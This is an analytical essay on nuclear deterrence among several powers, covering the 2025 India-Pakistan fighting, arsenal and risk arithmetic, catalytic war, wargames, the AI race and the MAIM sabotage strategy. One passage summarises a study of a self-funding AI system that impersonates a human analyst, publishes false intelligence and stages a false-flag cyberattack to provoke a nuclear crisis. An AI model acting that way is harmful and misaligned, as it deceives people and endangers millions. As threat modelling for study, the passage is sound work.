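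**India and Pakistan, May 2025.** On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistani-held Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. The two sides fought with aircraft, drones and missiles for three more days. India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

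Both governments admitted to far fewer deaths than at Kargil, but India attacked much deeper inside Pakistan than it had been willing to in 1999. This time the stronger state struck first across the border, which Pakistan's nuclear weapons were supposed to discourage. Indian leaders may have decided, as Snyder's version would suggest, that they could use more force without crossing the nuclear threshold than they once thought, but they may also simply have been angrier.

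Park concludes in *Nuclear Opportunism*, based on the conflicts of 2025, that deterrence creates a "strategic ceiling" that makes intense conventional fighting safer to start. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that opportunities to coerce a nuclear rival this way should be rare, because a state has to win a limited victory while holding back enough force to avoid escalation, and holding back makes it harder to win. The rival can also leave less room for such a victory by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. Four days of fighting in which both sides claimed success do not settle which view is right.

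The effects of nuclear weapons may appear mainly in indirect conflict, in which rivals avoid fighting each other directly, rather than in border wars. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. Using a new measure, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. For example, the superpowers armed each other's enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If this finding holds up, peace between nuclear states comes with harm to people in other countries.

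### Rarer wars can still do more harm

Even if nuclear weapons prevent wars, they could make the world more dangerous overall. The expected harm from war is its frequency multiplied by its severity. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight once every 50 years on average, and each war would kill 20 million people. The expected toll would be 400,000 deaths a year. Suppose that with nuclear weapons they would fight only once every 500 years, but each war would kill 500 million. Wars would be ten times rarer, but the expected toll would rise to a million deaths a year.

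In this example, nuclear weapons save lives on average only if a nuclear war would kill fewer than 200 million people.

Experience is a poor guide to whether nuclear weapons make the world safer on average. The chance of getting through 80 years without a great-power war would be about 20 percent in the hypothetical world without nuclear weapons and about 85 percent in the one with them. People in the world with nuclear weapons would almost certainly regard them as a success, even though they would be in more danger on average than people in the world without them.

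Rendall (2007) raised a moral objection to deterrence in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*. He thought one percent was not an outlandish estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of a war passes 50 percent after 69 years. He argued that deterrence makes life safer for each generation until a war comes, and that the people alive then and afterwards suffer for the safety earlier generations enjoyed.

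His argument assumes that the annual risk does not keep falling towards zero. If the risk started at one percent a year and halved every decade, the total chance of a war would never exceed about 14 percent. Nobody knows whether the risk is falling, and new rivalries could raise it.

Governments can control severity more easily. Rendall recommended that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each, which he thought would deter about as well and do less damage if deterrence failed. If the cuts reduced the toll in the example from 500 million to 100 million, the expected harm would fall to 200,000 deaths a year, half the figure for the world without nuclear weapons. But smaller arsenals may be easier to destroy in a first strike, so the cuts could also make nuclear war more likely.

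## Does deterrence hold among three or more nuclear powers?

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union planned their nuclear forces against each other and could largely ignore other countries' forces. Ignoring other forces is getting harder as China builds a third large one. Whether a third force upsets deterrence depends mostly on what each power wants its weapons to do.

### Matching two rivals or surviving them

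Suppose three powers have ten warheads each, and each decides it needs as many as the other two combined. The first builds up to 20. The second now faces 30 warheads, so it builds up to 30. The third then needs 50, and once it has them, the first needs 80.

This race has no end point. If the arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, the first power wants *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and the second wants *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so two of the powers can both succeed only if the third has no warheads. If there were only two powers, both could be satisfied with ten warheads each.

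Now suppose each power wants only assured retaliation. It thinks four warheads would be enough to deter a rival, and it keeps its warheads at sea, where half of them would survive the worst attack and reach their targets. With two rivals, it needs eight surviving warheads, so it must have 16. All three powers can have 16 at the same time. If one of them builds 100, the others have no reason to match it, as long as the extra warheads don't help it find their submarines. The number each power needs grows only in proportion to its number of rivals, so with nine mutually hostile powers, each would need 64.

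Deterrence is less secure if the 16 warheads sit in silos that everyone can locate. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. One rival with 16 warheads can destroy eight silos, leaving just enough warheads for retaliation. Two such rivals attacking together can destroy all 16 silos, the joint strike that worried Burns. A power with this kind of force therefore has to consider how many warheads its rivals have, even if it only wants to be able to retaliate.

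### The three arsenals in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. Russia had about 4,400. Russia and the United States together had 83 percent of the total, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States. China had about 620, up from 600 a year earlier. China is therefore a third great nuclear power mainly because its stockpile is growing, as it is still only about a seventh the size of Russia's.

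China already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, but most of its warheads are still in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon thought China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. An attacker that can't tell which silos are loaded has to aim at all of them, much as it would have to aim at the dummies in Waltz's small force. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has now.

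No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing them after the treaty ended, to give the two sides time to negotiate. President Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two governments stopped publishing the figures the treaty had required, so outside estimates are now less certain.

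The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China, which had rejected three-way talks since Trump first proposed them in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits, although Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The same organisation's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the result woefully insufficient because there were still no actual negotiations.

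Russia seems to be trying to stay level with the United States rather than to match the United States and China combined. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that when the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would respect its central limits as long as the United States did. Russia may also have had little choice, because its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches.

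China's aim is more disputed. Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) describes the build-up as a way for China to keep its ability to retaliate, and notes that China has proposed an agreement among nuclear states not to use the weapons first. Kristensen and Korda also think China is deploying some warheads to strengthen that ability. But Kadlec (2026), a senior Pentagon official, warned in testimony to Congress that a force of the planned size could help China keep the United States out of a regional war and settle it on Chinese terms. Both views could be true. Snyder's stability-instability paradox implies that a China that no longer fears a disarming strike might take more risks over Taiwan, even if it built the force only to retaliate.

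The United States hasn't decided whether its strategic force should grow to cover the combined targets in Russia and China. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials previewing a nuclear review would not say whether it should. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, came close to accepting that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, which Washington had long refused to accept. Congress has funded the reopening of missile tubes on submarines. Trump told Fox News before the Shenzhen summit, "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," but said that deep cuts would be hard for him.

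### Does the United States need a larger force?

The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argues in the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* that there is reason for alarm. If the United States, Russia and China each deployed 1,550 warheads, American planners might want 3,100 to match the other two combined, and Russian planners would probably want the same.

Krepinevich thought assured retaliation would face a similar problem. In 1964 Robert McNamara estimated that the United States needed 400 surviving warheads to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. With two such rivals it would need 800, because firing 400 at China would leave none to deter Russia. Krepinevich wrote that doubling this reserve would arguably require doubling the arsenal, and that neither rival would accept this.

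Doubling the reserve to deter two rivals is sound, but the conclusion depends on where the warheads are and on McNamara's figure, which Waltz considered absurdly high. If 20 warheads are enough to deter each rival, the United States needs 40 to survive an attack, far fewer than the 400 that Krepinevich expects to survive from a force of 1,550. Krepinevich acknowledged that submarines might provide the reserve. He pointed out that they must eventually return to port, but they don't all have to return at once.

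Krepinevich also considered whether a third power might make all three more cautious. Robert Oppenheimer had compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. With three scorpions, the winner of a fight between two may be too weak to face the third. In the silo example, a power that fires all 16 warheads destroys half of one rival's force and has nothing left to deter the other.

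He didn't find this reassuring. A government that expects an attack may fear that waiting would leave it facing the third power with a damaged force. The danger is much smaller for a state whose submarines can survive an attack and fire later.

Several American analysts want a larger force. In *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World*, Lowther and Cimbala call for parity with Russia and China combined, though they say that no credible estimate of the cost exists. Greg Weaver's paper, one of two in *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024), concludes that the United States may need more deployed warheads. Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) disagree in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*. They would change American strategy instead of adding weapons.

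Much of this disagreement is about targets. An Atlantic Council paper calls the American prohibition on targeting civilians a hidden reason for the size of the US force, which must be able to destroy military targets even after absorbing an attack. In 2021, satellite images revealed about 230 new Chinese silos. At two warheads per silo, covering them all would take about 460 warheads, or about 30 percent of what New START allowed. Each new silo China builds therefore raises the number of warheads the US needs if it plans to target silos, but not if it plans only to threaten unacceptable damage.

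Supporters of a larger force reply that the United States needs nuclear weapons for more than retaliation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that a lean force built around a survivable second strike would leave the country with too few options in a regional war. American allies also rely on a promise that the United States will use nuclear weapons on their behalf, and they may care about the overall balance even if it makes little difference to the safety of American cities.

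Whether Russia and China would act together also matters. NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence* distinguishes three situations: the two challengers act independently, they act as one, or the second moves only if the first has already upset the status quo. According to the essay, which concentrates on the third situation, existing theory is adequate for the first two. A state facing such opportunism needs to keep forces in reserve while it deals with the first challenger, but it doesn't need to match both arsenals.

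If Russia and China acted as one, parity would be possible, with 20 American warheads facing ten Russian and ten Chinese. But Russia would have to count China's ten as its own, because otherwise it would see an American force twice the size of its own. Russia's trust in China may not last. In 2000, few Chinese missiles could reach the United States, and most of those that could not were evidently meant for Russia and other neighbours.

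The critics have the better case on preventing a nuclear attack on the United States itself, since a secure reserve can deter two rivals without matching their arsenals. Protecting allies is harder. A larger US arsenal might help if Russia and China did not enlarge theirs in response, but they probably would.

### How much risk does each pair add?

Suppose that each of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states has a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war every year, and that the pairs are independent. The chance that at least one pair goes to war in a given year is

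1 − 0.999³⁶, or about 3.5 percent.

Over 20 years this comes to 51 percent, compared with 2 percent in a world with only one pair. The 0.1 percent is only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that spreading nuclear weapons is extremely dangerous even if deterrence nearly always works.

Counting every pair of nuclear powers overstates the danger because most pairs have no reason to fight. The United States, Britain and France are allies, which removes three pairs, and nobody expects a nuclear war between Britain and India. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025. Only the conflict between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on opposing sides. In two others, nuclear-armed states fought on the same side, Israel with the United States and Russia with North Korea.

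Seven pairs of nuclear powers can reasonably be considered hostile: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. This list roughly follows the disputes that Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, identifies as possible routes to nuclear war. The three pairs involving Russia and a NATO member are arguably a single confrontation, which would reduce the count to five.

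| Pairs counted | Number | Risk in one year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 3.5% | 51% |
| Hostile pairs | 7 | 0.7% | 13% |
| Hostile pairs, with NATO and Russia as one | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| One pair | 1 | 0.1% | 2% |

The hostile pairs aren't equally dangerous. If the yearly risk between India and Pakistan were 0.5 percent and the other six pairs stayed at 0.1 percent, the total would rise from 0.7 to 1.1 percent. One especially dangerous pair can therefore add more risk than several others combined.

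By the same reasoning, the effect of another nuclear state depends on its enemies. A tenth nuclear state would raise the number of pairs from 36 to 45, but it would add almost nothing to the total risk if it had no quarrel with the other nine. If Japan acquired nuclear weapons and became a nuclear rival of China, Russia and North Korea, the number of hostile pairs would rise from seven to ten, and the yearly risk would rise to about 1 percent. The list of hostile pairs also changes over time. China and the Soviet Union would have been near the top of it in 1969, but Russia and China are now partners.

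The other doubtful assumption is that each pair's risk of war is independent of the others'. A war over Taiwan might draw in North Korea or give Russia an opportunity in Europe. If the same events tend to push several pairs into war at once, nuclear wars will be rarer but involve more states. In the extreme case, all seven hostile pairs would go to war together or not at all. The yearly chance of nuclear war would then be only 0.1 percent, but the war would involve eight of the nine nuclear powers.

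### Wars that need an outsider

Counting pairs also leaves out wars that a third party provokes, which strategists call catalytic wars. In the usual version, the third party is a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group that expects to gain from a fight between two others, or from a crisis that forces a powerful patron to come to its aid.

If there were only two nuclear powers and no other country mattered, no outsider could provoke a nuclear war between them. With nine, each of the 36 pairs has seven nuclear-armed outsiders that could try to provoke one, which makes 252 combinations, or 49 if we count only the hostile pairs. Few of these outsiders would want a nuclear war between others, since they would suffer from the fallout and economic collapse, and the victims might discover who was responsible. But as more countries acquire nuclear weapons, the number of combinations grows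 faster than the number of pairs.

Roberts (2000), in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, described crises among three or more nuclear states as largely uncharted territory. He worried that a third state might see great benefits in joining a war after the first two had exhausted themselves. Each of the first two would therefore have to keep weapons in reserve against the third, or try to settle the war before the third joined.

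A third power can also set off a crisis without meaning to. Krepinevich's *Lighting the Path Ahead* describes a hypothetical crisis in 2041 in which Pakistan readies its nuclear forces and India responds. China, Russia and the United States then raise their own alert levels, each partly because the others have. This is a planning scenario rather than a forecast, but each step in it is a reasonable precaution.

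Deterrence by punishment also requires the victim to know whom to punish. A missile launched from land shows where it came from, but a cyberattack on a warning system may not. Bracken (2019) points out in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* that the attacker could be a state trying to upset the stability between two others. He thinks people put too much trust in intelligence agencies to identify the attacker, given how badly those agencies have missed surprise attacks since Pearl Harbor.

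A crisis makes a government more likely to blame the wrong state for an attack. Suppose a government believes that its known rival is nine times as likely as a third state to attack its satellites. The satellites fail, and the technical evidence fits both suspects equally well. The government will be 90 percent sure that its rival did it, even if the third state was responsible. The evidence would have to favour the third state by nine to one to make the two equally likely. If the government also thinks the failure is the start of a disarming strike, it may have only minutes to investigate.

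In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that the outsider could be an AI system instead of a human group. He considers systems that could earn enough money to pay for their own computing and keep running without human help, and he thinks they are probably getting closer. They could set off a crisis without touching a nuclear weapon or its command system.

In one of his examples, an AI system poses online as a human analyst and builds an excellent record of analyzing one country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival's intelligence agency believes the report, concludes it has less warning time than it thought, and raises its alert level. In another example, two nuclear states are competing to regulate the computers the system runs on, and the system stages a cyberattack on one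 state and blames the other.

Panda notes that a reasonably well-aligned AI system should not deliberately cause a nuclear war, but he worries that one might cause a crisis while pursuing something more mundane, such as computing power. An AI system might be harder to deter than a state, because it has no cities to threaten and may have no fixed location. But it would depend on data centres and power stations that a nuclear war could destroy, so a system able to foresee this would have reason to stop short of war. It might still misjudge how far the crisis would go. Even if investigators found the system, the state under attack might believe that its enemy controlled the AI.

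Two nuclear powers may not be safe from catalytic war, in which an outsider provokes them into fighting each other. If the outsider can be a piece of software, reducing the number of nuclear states does not remove it.

### Two experiments

Because there are so few historical cases, some researchers have used games with human players. *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) describes 17 runs of a simulation in which students governed seven imaginary nations. At first the nations belonged to two alliances, and only the leader of each alliance had nuclear weapons. Partway through, the other nations acquired them too.

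After nuclear weapons spread in the game, the world's division into two alliances began to break down. Members of each alliance felt less threatened by the opposing one and more threatened by states in their own. This fits the argument that a state with its own deterrent needs a protector less. But comparing play before and after the spread can't fully separate the effect of the weapons from that of the players' growing experience, and the players were students who didn't risk losing real cities.

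The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran a different kind of game between November 2004 and January 2005. *Nuclear Games* (Spring, 2008) describes seven players loosely based on North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Taiwan, Russia and the United States. Guns represented nuclear missiles. The Russian and American players had 200 shots each, though the Russian gun was prone to malfunction, and the other five players had 15 each. In each round, players chose how friendly or hostile to be towards each of the others, and whether to draw, aim, fire or give up their weapons. They could also negotiate privately, within limits.

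The game tested missile defence, in the form of a bulletproof vest that stopped some of the shots. The organisers played it four times.

| Who could have a vest | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Shooting war |
| The American player only | Shooting war; all the others died and the American player was badly wounded |
| Selected other players, but not the American one | No shots |
| The American player and selected others | No shots |

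In the second game, the North Korean, Chinese and Russian players formed an alliance, and Spring blamed the war on two of their miscalculations. He concluded that extending mutual assured destruction to many powers would be a bad choice, and that widely shared defences might make such a world more stable.

Four games are far too few to support this. Even if the vests had no effect and two of the four games ended in war, there would be a one in six chance that those were the first two. Any players who took part more than once could also have learned from the earlier disasters. Spring ran the games himself and could forbid any move he thought would disrupt the test of his hypothesis. The North Korean player had instructions to consider aggression even when the odds were poor, which built some of the danger of war into the games.

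The game shows how quickly coalitions can shift when seven armed players bargain. But every game had seven players, so it can't show whether seven nuclear powers are more dangerous than two.

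## Would AI give its possessors an assured retaliation of their own?

A state that falls far behind in AI keeps the nuclear weapons it already has. The American political scientist James Fearon thinks these weapons matter more than anything AI is likely to add. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today nobody can safely invade it, and the United States, despite its enormous lead in warheads and wealth, has not even persuaded it to stop developing weapons. A lead in AI might bring better drones and faster growth, but Fearon doubts that these would make an invasion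 safer.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A nuclear power that had lost the AI race could therefore resist an attempt to overthrow its government. It would have more trouble if the country ahead in AI only wanted a trade concession or a disputed island.

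All this assumes that the leader's AI can't find the other side's missiles or shoot them down. A state without nuclear weapons, or with weapons it no longer trusts, would need some other way to hurt the leader.

### Could AI do the punishing?

Cyberattack is the obvious candidate for such a retaliation. A power could hide malicious software in its rival's electricity grid and threaten to black out the country if attacked. The software would cost far less than a fleet of submarines, and the power could use it, like a nuclear missile, to hurt the rival's population without first defeating its army.

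Software hidden in a rival's networks for retaliation may be less likely to survive a search than hidden missiles. Even a rival with a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten missiles will probably miss at least one. But ten pieces of software may have got in through the same flaw, so a rival that finds one knows how to look for the rest. The chance of losing all ten could be close to 90 percent.

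An old missile can still destroy a city, as Waltz pointed out, but a cyberweapon has to get past other software. An attack written for last year's network may fail against this year's, and the leader in AI will presumably have the best defences. AI-enabled retaliation is therefore least reliable against the rival a state most needs to deter. Drones have the same weakness, since they must get past the leader's drones.

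The damage may also be too brief. Fearon thinks that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would have only temporary effects, so an attacker would have to follow it by bombing the country or overthrowing the government. Most attacks on power grids would probably have temporary effects too. A ten-day blackout would be terrible, but a government that expected to dominate the world for decades might accept it.

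A deterrent also has to be known to the enemy. A nuclear power can parade its missiles, but a state that has broken into a rival's power grid can't deter the rival by keeping the intrusion secret, and proving it shows the rival where to look.

Cyberweapons may do better at making governments doubt their own forces. If both sides have penetrated each other's military systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, and Fearon thinks this could be a mild force for peace. This is deterrence by denial, and it disappears if one side's AI can find all the intrusions in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems.

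Nuclear weapons also limit what a state can threaten to do with software. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, as Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state without nuclear weapons would take a huge risk by causing a blackout in a country that had them.

Biological weapons could do more lasting harm, and AI may make them easier to develop. Fearon is slightly more worried about terrorists using them than about states doing so, partly because a state has to keep its own population from getting sick. A state's threat to use them is hard to believe if the disease would probably spread to its own people. AI might give a state several useful additions to a nuclear deterrent, but none looks like a good substitute for one.

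### Why might the danger fail to slow a race?

Nuclear retaliation punishes a state that strikes first. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that nothing similar restrains a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all the intellectual work that people do), even if the race could result in a global catastrophe.

Tan's nuclear case involves a state considering a disarming strike that costs *I* to carry out. The strike succeeds with probability *p*, and the state then wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, the victim retaliates and does damage *D*. If the state does nothing, it neither gains nor loses. The strike pays only if

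*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* > 0,

so the prize must be worth more than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

In the AI race, the first power to deploy its system wins the whole prize if the system is safe, which has probability *p*. If it is unsafe, both powers suffer *D*. The power that waited gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe. The expected results are therefore

leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

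follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which one a power prefers. Each power prefers to be first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*, however large *D* is. The table uses *I* = 1 and *D* = 100.

| Chance of success | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to make leading the AI race better than following |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
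| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

Doubling *D* roughly doubles the figures for a nuclear strike and leaves those for the AI race unchanged.

The nuclear column also shows the prize at which the leader would gain on average by deploying the AI system. Tan calls the range between the two columns the suicide region. If the chance of success is 50 percent and the prize is worth 50, for example, the leader can expect to lose 26 and the follower 50. Each power would therefore rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed a system.

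Tan thinks a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race much. It might convince both powers that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* has no effect on who wants to be first. The disaster could even speed up the race if each power thinks its own system is safer. With *D* at 100, a power that gives itself a 50 percent chance of success and its rival only 40 percent would want to go first even if the prize were worthless.

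The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI depends heavily on what happens to a state that waits. Tan assumes that waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case, but that the other power will go ahead in the AI case. If a nuclear state were sure that its rival would strike first and do the same damage *D*, it would lose 100 by waiting, and striking first would look attractive even without a prize. This is close to the danger Wohlstetter saw in vulnerable bombers. If two AI powers could trust each other to stop, neither would lose anything by waiting, and the prize needed to justify deployment at even odds would go back up to 102.

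A state with missiles safely at sea can wait because an enemy gains little by striking first, but an AI power can't if second place is worth nothing. Tan shows that sharing the prize would help much only if the shares were nearly equal. At even odds, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, and raising it to 102 takes about 49 percent. A rule that both powers would get similar benefits from AI might work if they believed it, but a power that is about to win is unlikely to.

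The other assumption is that the catastrophe hurts both powers equally. A penalty that falls only on the leader would restore the incentive for restraint. Tan suggests making the leader put up money that it would lose if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. He calculates that a deposit large enough to solve the problem fully would be twice the cost of the catastrophe, and concedes that no company or state could pay this.

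Assured retaliation could be a penalty of the same kind. Suppose the leader can collect its prize only by subjugating the follower, which would then retaliate with probability *r* and do damage *R*. Leaving aside the follower's own losses, the prize must now exceed *I*/*p* + *rR*. With even odds of success, a 50 percent chance of retaliation and damage of 100, the threshold rises from 2 to 52. Fearon's argument for the nuclear deterrent therefore also counts against Tan's pessimism, at least where the prize is conquest. If the leader wanted only immense wealth, few people would believe that a rival would start a nuclear war to prevent that.

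### Threatening the project instead of the country

If nobody can punish the winner of an AI race afterwards, its rivals may try to stop anyone from winning. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this idea. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

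The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate everyone else, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. Rivals could not rely on that state's promise to use it peacefully. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. This could turn a small advantage into an enormous one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

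Rivals would therefore want to stop the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. The most advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have poor security. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

MAIM's escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe steps that starts with spying and covert interference with a model's training and can end with the physical destruction of AI infrastructure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists cyberattacks, sabotage that is hard to trace, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most extreme steps he lists are nuclear, including a burst high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent, but he thinks each step is much less likely than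 the one before it.

MAIM's supporters say this situation is already taking shape and that governments should make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid defences that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also let rivals see enough of what happens inside the data centres to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

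The comparison with nuclear deterrence can be misleading. A nuclear state can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it pre-emption, but strategists usually use the term "preventive attack" for stopping a rival from becoming stronger.

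Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither superpower being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to carry out a first strike. MAIM also fails Waltz's second requirement for a deterrent force, that its owner should not have to use it early in response to what may be a false alarm.

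### How many vetoes?

In a traditional balance of power, several weaker states may have to join forces to stop the strongest. Under MAIM one saboteur may be enough, so each rival has something like the veto in Kaplan's imagined world where any state can destroy any other. Suppose each power has a 50 percent chance of stopping a rival's bid for dominance and a 1 percent chance a year of attacking a given rival's harmless project by mistake, and that all these chances are independent.

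| AI powers | Chance that rivals stop a bid for dominance | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 94% | 18% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 52% |

Having more powers makes a successful bid less likely, as believers in a balance among many powers would hope. But the number of mistaken attacks grows faster than the number of powers, because every power watches every other.

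A saboteur doesn't have to be an AI power, either. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If two of the nine nuclear-armed states were building advanced AI and the other eight were watching each of them, there would be 16 pairs of watcher and project, and the yearly chance of a mistaken attack would be about 15 percent. Allies would probably be more forgiving, so the number of dangerous pairs should be smaller.

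### Would anyone know when to act?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies would have trouble judging a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come suddenly, or in several laboratories at once. Spying on a rival's AI can look like an attempt to steal it, which gives both sides another reason for secrecy.

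A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack it. Or it might miss a real project until it was too late.

Better intelligence would help with both errors, but a government that guards against one usually becomes more likely to commit the other. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is about to succeed. If analysts would detect 90 percent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one, about five out of six alarms will be false. If they demand stronger evidence, they might cut that rate to 1 percent but detect only half of real attempts. Even then, about half the alarms would be false.

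Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments will spy on each other's AI projects anyway, and agreed inspections would make mistakes less likely. The danger may well exist without MAIM, but a government that has already decided when it may attack a data centre is surely more likely to act on a false alarm.

The speed of an intelligence recursion also matters. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, thought one might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, which would leave time to respond. If it proves too fast, they would move the red line to an earlier stage of development, which would allow more time, but the evidence of danger would be weaker.

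### Can a red line be measured?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else once the warheads land. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event this clear. A leader could increase its computing power and the size of its models a little at a time without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack.

MAIM's supporters propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the red line. But if AI systems did half of a laboratory's research one year, 70 percent the next and 90 percent the year after, the laboratory could keep a few people involved and insist that its research was not fully automatic. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. If he is right, a red line would be hard to draw, but it might also be less necessary, because no single step would let one state dominate the rest.

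Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also contain vague words like "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. And if talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

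This is a good answer to the claim that vague threats never work. The power grid example is less helpful, because both sides would know when the power had gone out, whatever they thought about the proper response, while under MAIM they may disagree about whether anything has happened.

Governments could try to agree on a numerical limit instead. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

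But a single figure like this misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had far more training in AI research, the ability MAIM's supporters fear most. A perplexity limit would give the two sides something definite to argue about, but satellites can't measure perplexity, so a rival government could check compliance only if it had access to the model. Otherwise it would have to trust figures from the people it suspects.

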